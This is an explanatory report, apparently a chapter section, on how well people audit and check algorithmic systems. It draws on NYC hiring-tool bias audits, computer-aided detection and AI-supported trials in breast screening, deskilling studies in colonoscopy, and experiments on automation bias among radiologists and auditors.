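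An auditor can also combine data from several employers and jobs, but this can hide disparities in individual positions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had scored using online games. The tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. In the paper's hypothetical example, a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall.

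Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Auditors are allowed to use invented test data if an employer has too little real data. In at least one case, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will usually make a tool look fair regardless of how it treats real people.

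Missing information was much more common. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left these people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would fall to 30% and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this kind of extreme assumption. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the applicants whose group was known.

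Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if employers rely on it alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave it slightly more weight would need an audit.

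For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, or they may have had no tool that it covered. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance" because they could count only the employers that complied.

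Only 9 of the 386 ratios in those audits were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, auditors had said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Not publishing would be rational, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. Employers did publish some bad results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits, which is compatible with the first figure because one audit can report dozens of ratios.

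In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. They said city staff had not used their own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

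The comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that carries out bias audits, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Relying on complaints is a serious weakness, because rejected applicants often cannot tell that software was involved. The department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement.

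### Rituals and records

An audit that uses random numbers is an extreme case of what Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, called "rituals of verification" in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power argued that auditors had come to check an organisation's systems of control more than the work those systems were meant to control. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. Auditors certified the records, which reassured outsiders whether or not the work had improved. Power also observed that when an audit fails, people tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing works.

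AI companies already hold certificates that invite this criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand what they are building.

Power did not measure how often audits become rituals, and this outcome is not inevitable. The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, for example, were much more accurate than the old ones.

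Paperwork can also help after something goes wrong. JPMorgan's investigators could trace the bad formula and find out who had approved the model. Car makers have to list in their applications any software that alters the emission controls. Volkswagen left its software out, so the EPA could charge it with that omission as well as with the emissions. If a hospital finds that its cancer software missed a tumour, a change control plan and a version log can help the company work out which update caused the problem.

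But those records became useful only after someone had noticed a trading loss, dirty exhaust or a missed tumour. Local Law 144 does not require anyone to find out whether the applicants a tool rejected could have done the job. An employer could keep every required audit in order and still reject good applicants for years without anyone having a reason to check the records.

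## Screening records: what happened when radiologists worked with computer flags

When a radiologist misses a cancer, doctors usually find and record it later, whereas employers usually don't learn that hiring software rejected a good applicant. Screening programmes can therefore count how often radiologists were right, with and without software that flags possible cancers. US regulators first approved such software in 1998, so the records go back more than 25 years.

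### Why computer-aided detection spread

With computer-aided detection, or CAD, the radiologist first read the mammogram unaided. The program then marked any spots it scored as suspicious, and she went back to each one and decided whether to recall the woman. She was supposed to use the marks only to add recalls, never to drop one she had already decided on.

Researchers first tested computer-aided detection (CAD) on old mammograms of women whose diagnoses they knew. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) describes one such test, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with cancer. CAD marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers thought the original radiologists should have caught. With its help, the 19 radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of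 17%.

In the test, CAD led to about two false recalls for each extra cancer found, but a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, only about 5 in 1,000 do. If the same percentages for detection and false recalls held there, CAD would lead to about 140 false recalls for each extra cancer found.

The FDA approved CAD in 1998 based on promising results from test sets. Paying for it also seemed plausible, because two radiologists find more small cancers than one, as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) notes, and a program costs less than a second radiologist. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised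 its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

### What the clinics' records showed

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice. They linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states to cancer registries, which record the cancers diagnosed in a region. Seven of the clinics had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after.

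Lehman and colleagues later compared readings with and without CAD, using 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists who read them used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. The researchers could also compare the same radiologist's readings with and without CAD for 107 radiologists who had worked both at sites that used it and at sites that didn't.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that radiologists flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammograms they passed as normal.

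| Readings | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, seven clinics before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 4.15 |
| The same clinics after CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all readings without CAD | 87.3% | 91.4% | 4.1 |
| All readings with CAD | 85.3% | 91.6% | 4.1 |
| The 107 radiologists without CAD | 89.6% | 89.6% | – |
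| The same radiologists with CAD | 83.3% | 90.7% | – |

After the seven clinics adopted CAD, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, but radiologists found hardly any more cancers. The apparent gain in sensitivity could easily be chance, because only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found. That is close to the 140 false recalls implied by the 2003 test. This suggests that the test measured the radiologists' behaviour fairly well, but included so many women with cancer that it hid how many false recalls there would be for each extra cancer found.

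Radiologists may have learned to ignore more of the CAD marks. NEJM Clinician summarised a later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres. At centres that adopted CAD, the recall rate rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change.

Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure, even when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. Most worryingly, the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD missed about 10% of cancers without it and 17% with it. The miss rate should not rise if radiologists read carefully first and use the marks only to add recalls. They may have read less carefully because they expected the program to catch anything they missed, or they may have changed their minds when it marked nothing. In an earlier experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to report a visible tumour if CAD had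 left it unmarked.

Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result. The 107 radiologists did only about an eighth of their readings without CAD, so the estimate is imprecise, and the sites without CAD may have differed in other ways. The evidence that CAD failed to help is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

The number of false marks probably explains much of the disappointment, because a radiologist who has correctly dismissed 2,000 marks in a row has good reason to dismiss the next one. CAD put up to four marks on an average mammogram. On the most optimistic view Lehman and colleagues considered, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

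CAD was also best at marking calcifications, which are often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some cases of DCIS would never become dangerous. In the clinics Fenton and colleagues studied, DCIS made up 28% of the cancers found before the clinics adopted CAD and 37% of those found afterward. By 2015 Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on CAD.

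### The German safety net

The software in PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, interrupts radiologists much less often. The study covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and she was in the AI group if at least one used the viewer that came with the AI.

Before anyone read the images, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations, about 57% of the total, as normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted a radiologist if she judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal.

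After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that with AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 18% (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%). The radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. This was a much better result than at Fenton's clinics, which had made many more recalls and found almost no extra cancers.

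About one safety-net alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is often enough to justify a careful look at each alert. These alerts led to about 12% of the cancer diagnoses in the AI group. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, so both the alerts and the radiologists' own reading helped catch cancers that would otherwise have been missed.

These comparisons depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once until the company added that feature during the study. As a result, 47% of the examinations in the control group lacked the normal tag, compared with 41% in the AI group. Nearly all the cancers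 were in examinations without the tag.

The raw figures are therefore less favourable to the AI. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. They recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After learning of the switching from users, Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to adjust for whether the AI had tagged an examination as normal and which radiologists had read it. A simpler comparison, limited to examinations without the normal tag, also favours the AI group, where radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, against 12.5 in the control group.

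An observational study cannot establish that its findings are unbiased, though Eisemann and colleagues describe theirs that way. Radiologists may have chosen a viewer for reasons nobody recorded, and some of the study's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software. But the gain in detection held up under several other methods of adjustment, and MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, also found more cancers with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026, notes that before-and-after audits of programmes that adopted AI report larger gains than MASAI did, and advises caution about the audits' results.

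As with CAD, many of the extra cancers found in Germany were DCIS, which made up 0.6 of the one extra case per 1,000 women. The estimated rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Fewer women should develop interval cancers in the two or three years after screening if AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, but that number will hardly change if it is mostly finding harmless ones.

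### Learning the truth years later

Unless a woman has a biopsy, the screening programme has to wait and see whether she develops cancer. The US studies counted a normal reading as a miss if a registry recorded breast cancer within a year. Showing that an alarm was false can take longer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), Norwegian researchers waited for two more clear screening rounds, up to six years of follow-up, before accepting that a woman with a high AI score did not have cancer.

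Radiologists can then re-examine the original images to judge whether they should have seen the cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) describes such a review of 46 interval cancers. The reviewers judged that radiologists had missed eight, and they found no sign of cancer on the original images in 19 cases and only slight signs in the other 19. An AI model marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11. A programme that counted every interval cancer as a radiologist's mistake would blame radiologists for many tumours they could not have seen.

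Once a programme knows the outcomes, it can test new software on its old images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports such a test of Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54% of the cancers, and the first radiologist detected 44%. Both figures are well below the 85% or so in the US studies, probably because the researchers waited much longer for cancers to appear. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers.

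When researchers ran Google's system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect their care, its scores had shifted and the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a mammogram. A screening programme can calibrate its threshold because it can keep comparing the scores with what happened to the women. Few other experts get such regular feedback. An auditor, for example, may never learn that a set of accounts she approved was false.

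The feedback is more useful to a whole programme than to one radiologist, who will see only about ten cancers in 2,000 screening mammograms. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 136 of the 271 radiologists read no mammograms from women with cancer.

Outcome data can also make software look better than it is. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares two versions of one model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update improved the model on cancers that radiologists already caught, but not on the ones they missed.

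A good average can also hide poor results for particular patients. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that the tool located only 3 of 18 interval cancers in women who had had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. And registries can't show whether a case of DCIS would ever have harmed the woman, so they count every such diagnosis as a success.

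### Losing the skill to check

Even good feedback is of little use to a checker who has lost the skill to act on it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to weaken this skill in operators who monitor industrial plants and take control when something goes wrong. Physical skills fade without use, and people gain a working knowledge of a process only by controlling it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent years just watching may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which is when they need the most skill.

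Bainbridge saw another difficulty that more practice would not solve. A company may automate decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, and then ask a human to judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Breast screening partly avoids this problem because biopsies and registries can eventually show whether the radiologist or the software was right, though the radiologist has to decide before those results are available.

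Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Late in 2021, four Polish centres began to use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after the doctors had become used to it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

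Something other than a loss of skill may explain the alarming fall of six percentage points in about three months. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this gap important.

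Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Since AI usually raises the rate, the doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, or the later patients may have had fewer of them. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but not for everything that might have changed.

Much of the fall also came from five doctors, the women in the group, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the other 14 fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the high early rates may have been due to luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

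Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss in detection. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the researchers took it away. Among the experienced doctors, it stayed between 27% and 28%.

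Both studies can be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their study leaves room for doubt, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors may have become worse at finding polyps too small to be counted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Bainbridge's argument is plausible for medicine, but so far there is little evidence that it holds there.

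She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills because they had never learned to work without automation. None of these studies can test this concern, since even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

As remedies, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was not possible, training them on simulators. The German safety net preserves some of this practice, because radiologists make their own judgement before they see an alert. The normal tag works against such practice, as radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither the tag nor a safety-net warning.

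Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody read the tagged examinations, the workload would fall by 57% and the gain in cancer detection would shrink only from 17.6% to 16.7%. But radiologists would then get much less practice, especially at reading ordinary mammograms. They could practise on stored mammograms with known outcomes, though programmes would have to set aside time for this. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in.

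## Controlled experiments: professionals checking machine advice

In the German screening study, radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from the software. In the Swedish trial, MASAI, researchers instead randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

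Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table shows these results and the number of readings the radiologists did.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
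| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, or about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1.

### What the 12% means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design suits AI-supported screening because its main attraction is saving radiologists' time. The margin was 20%, or about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

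A ratio of 0.88 is a 12% reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reported that AI had "achieved" this reduction and quoted a radiologist who called it clinically relevant. But the rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 41% of such trials. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of a third to an increase of 18%.

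The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be luck (p = 0.031), but it doesn't mean that radiologists missed far fewer dangerous cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Most of the gain comes from those 76 extra cancers, and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers such as DCIS, although about half of those were high-grade and so more likely to become dangerous.

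The AI may have brought a real benefit. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, against 89 in the control group, and 38 interval cancers that were larger than two centimetres or had spread further, against 48. Gommers and colleagues present these differences only descriptively, and the trial covered only one country and one AI system.

### What the trial did not test

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three ways to use AI in screening: as an independent reader that replaces one of two radiologists, as a tool that sorts examinations, and as an assistant that advises the radiologist while she reads. MASAI combined sorting with advice, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

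The trial's designers had decided in advance which scores called for a second reader, so no radiologist had to judge whether a particular low score was trustworthy enough to do without one. Radiologists did have to judge the AI's marks, but the trial measured only the final totals. If some accepted bad marks and others ignored good ones, the 80.5% and 98.5% figures include those mistakes, and nobody can separate them out. To find out whether radiologists can tell when the AI is wrong, researchers have to show them wrong advice and see what they do.

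### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious an image looks. The researchers supplied a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 suggestions were wrong.

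A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans. In some of the scans, an AI had mistaken a harmless variation in a blood vessel for an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge. The table compares the two experiments by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, with a false AI mark |
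|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It appeared to protect the brain-scan readers completely, though this result is based on 30 readings. But even the most experienced mammogram readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

The mammogram figures probably overstate the damage. Every image came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have done alone, and correct suggestions may account for some of the 80%. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the percentages to clinics, because the system was simulated and wrong far more often than a real product would be. It isn't obvious which way the high error rate biases the result, since someone who sees an error in every third or fourth case has more chance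 to become suspicious than someone who sees one in every fifty.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by commercial software. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again with the software six weeks later. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the software missed the cancer in 14 of them. In those 14, the median share of cancers the readers found fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

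Readers did better with the software even when it marked something harmless. In 14 such cases, the share of readings that correctly judged the woman healthy rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases. Without the software, six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman. After it showed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, only two still did. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

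Eye tracking suggested that readers looked a little less carefully at the cancers the software had missed, fixing their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47. This drop seems too small to explain so many missed cancers, so readers may often have seen the tumour and dismissed it. Alternatively, they may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would also have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. A group that read the cases twice without AI could have ruled this out.

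Experiments built around mistakes leave out the cases where software helps. The Radiological Society of North America describes a 2025 experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, using AI whose output nobody had manipulated. The radiologists were more accurate overall with the AI, though the researchers found no clear difference in sensitivity or specificity taken separately. They also spent longer looking at the areas that contained a tumour. However, marks that help radiologists find one tumour can also distract them from another that the software has missed.

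Following wrong advice is not always a sign of bad judgement. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time alone, the software is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept every answer, including the mistakes. She would then score zero in an experiment that tested her only on those mistakes. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to a machine as its answers become harder to verify independently. Some of this deference is no doubt laziness, but some of it may be reasonable.

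The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge trust in ordinary hospitals. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates didn't change, which is mildly reassuring. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all of them, so at least one group probably trusted the software too much or too little.

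### Giving good advice too little weight

Other radiologists gained almost nothing from good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an estimate from 2019 software, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

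By that standard, the software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the software's. Having the clinical history, which the software didn't have, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average conceals two effects that cancelled out. When the software was confident that a disease was absent, seeing its estimate made the radiologists more accurate. When it was unsure, they became less accurate. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

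log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

Strength here means the factor by which the software's estimate should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 50% likely, and the software's evidence should multiply the odds by 16. She should end up at 94%, but with b at 0.26, the odds only about double and she ends up at 67%.

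Underweighting wastes good advice, but by itself it shouldn't make a radiologist less accurate than she was without the advice. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the software's estimate as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in ten has a certain disease. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks the disease is 60% likely, and the software gives 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual 10%, she takes it as further support and raises her estimate. But the software's estimate is based on the same shadow, and it would normally be higher for a shadow that suspicious, so the 30% should have made her less sure. Goldman's formula for a second expert includes this correction. The researchers calculated that leaving it out would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

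The radiologists who trusted fake suggestions about mammograms may not have been so different from those who undervalued real estimates about chest X-rays. Someone who gives software a quarter of the weight it deserves can still make extra mistakes when it is wrong. The tasks also differed, and adopting a ready-made category is probably easier than revising a probability.

Doctors have made similarly poor use of language models. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. The median score was 76% for those who could consult a language model and 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. In a later trial, GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence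 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Those models are long out of date, and a better model would outperform the doctors consulting it by a wider margin unless they also became better at using it.

### Auditors who preferred a human specialist

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) compared how auditors responded to a machine's advice and to the same advice from a person, which none of these medical experiments did. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details. The auditors reviewed a fictional bank's estimate of its losses on bad loans. Evidence from their own firm suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, but the bank's managers were confident in their method and preferred not to change the figure. Some of the 170 auditors learned that the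 evidence came from the firm's human specialists, while the others learned that the same evidence came from its AI system, Amadeus.

Auditors responded differently to human specialists and the AI when the managers had used a structured method, applying market data to every loan in the same way. They proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the specialists had contradicted the managers, and $11.2 million if the AI had. When the managers had relied on their loan officers' judgement, the average corrections were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that could be due to chance.

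The managers' structured method looked more objective than it was. The audit firm had used three indices of property prices, but the managers had used only the two that rose fastest. An auditor inclined to doubt the machine could defend that doubt by citing the managers' structured method. This is worrying because a company that wants to inflate its profits can also use a structured method.

The evidence for this pattern is a little fragile. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had answered questions about the case incorrectly, and with them included, the effect of the AI no longer differs significantly between the two methods. Only 4% of the auditors had ever worked with AI on an audit, so people who now use it every day may react differently. How a firm describes the system may also matter. In a later study by two of the same researchers, how much people relied on an AI depended on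 how the firm described the AI's ability to adapt (Gies College of Business, 2025).

### Judging first, and seeing an explanation

An obvious way to protect a checker's judgement is to make her commit to an answer before she sees the machine's. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested this remedy together with visual explanations in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. The readings were at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category.

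Recording their own view first barely helped radiologists resist wrong AI advice, going by the figures in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they had already recorded their own view, they abandoned a correct answer for the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the second should have been much lower if a first reading gave strong protection.

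A correct judgement may not lead to the correct action. In a simulation described in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to match the estimate. They seldom did the reverse, choosing the right plan after giving the wrong category.

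Recording the first answer is still useful because it lets a hospital count how often advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the opposite. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which people answered before seeing the advice, because this order reveals how they rely on it. A hospital that records only final decisions can't distinguish a radiologist who checked the software's advice and agreed from one who has stopped checking.

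The heatmaps worked much better. With them, radiologists followed the altered advice in 17.8% of readings when they saw it before making their own judgment and 17.2% when they saw it afterward, about half the earlier rates. Among the least experienced, the rate when the advice came first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. After statistical adjustment, the overall odds of following advice that came first still fell by 44%, compared with about 62% in the raw counts.

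This result may not carry over to real mistakes. The researchers changed the recommendation after the AI had analysed the image. If the heatmap still came from the original analysis, as seems likely, it could contradict the altered recommendation and alert the radiologist to the error. When an AI misreads an image, its heatmap comes from the same misreading and may look consistent with the recommendation. The radiologists also always did the readings with heatmaps last, after seeing the images twice.

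*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, however, that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong advice more. Plain warnings don't seem reliable either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions research in which clinicians followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even when told the system was unreliable.

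### Confidence, training and accountability

Machine advice could also include a measure of confidence. The chest X-ray software always gave its advice as a probability. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare it with a version that gave no probability, but their results show that a stated probability is not enough for checkers to use the advice well. Radiologists made worse use of the software when the probability it gave indicated uncertainty. They may have read an estimate of 40% as a mild warning, when it often added little to what they had already seen.

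In preparation, the radiologists had read about the software's accuracy, studied its output for 50 example patients and passed a short test on the instructions. Hardly any said they found it confusing. Longer training with feedback might work better, since about half of them did improve with the software. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which the radiologists with the most realistic view of their own accuracy gained the most.

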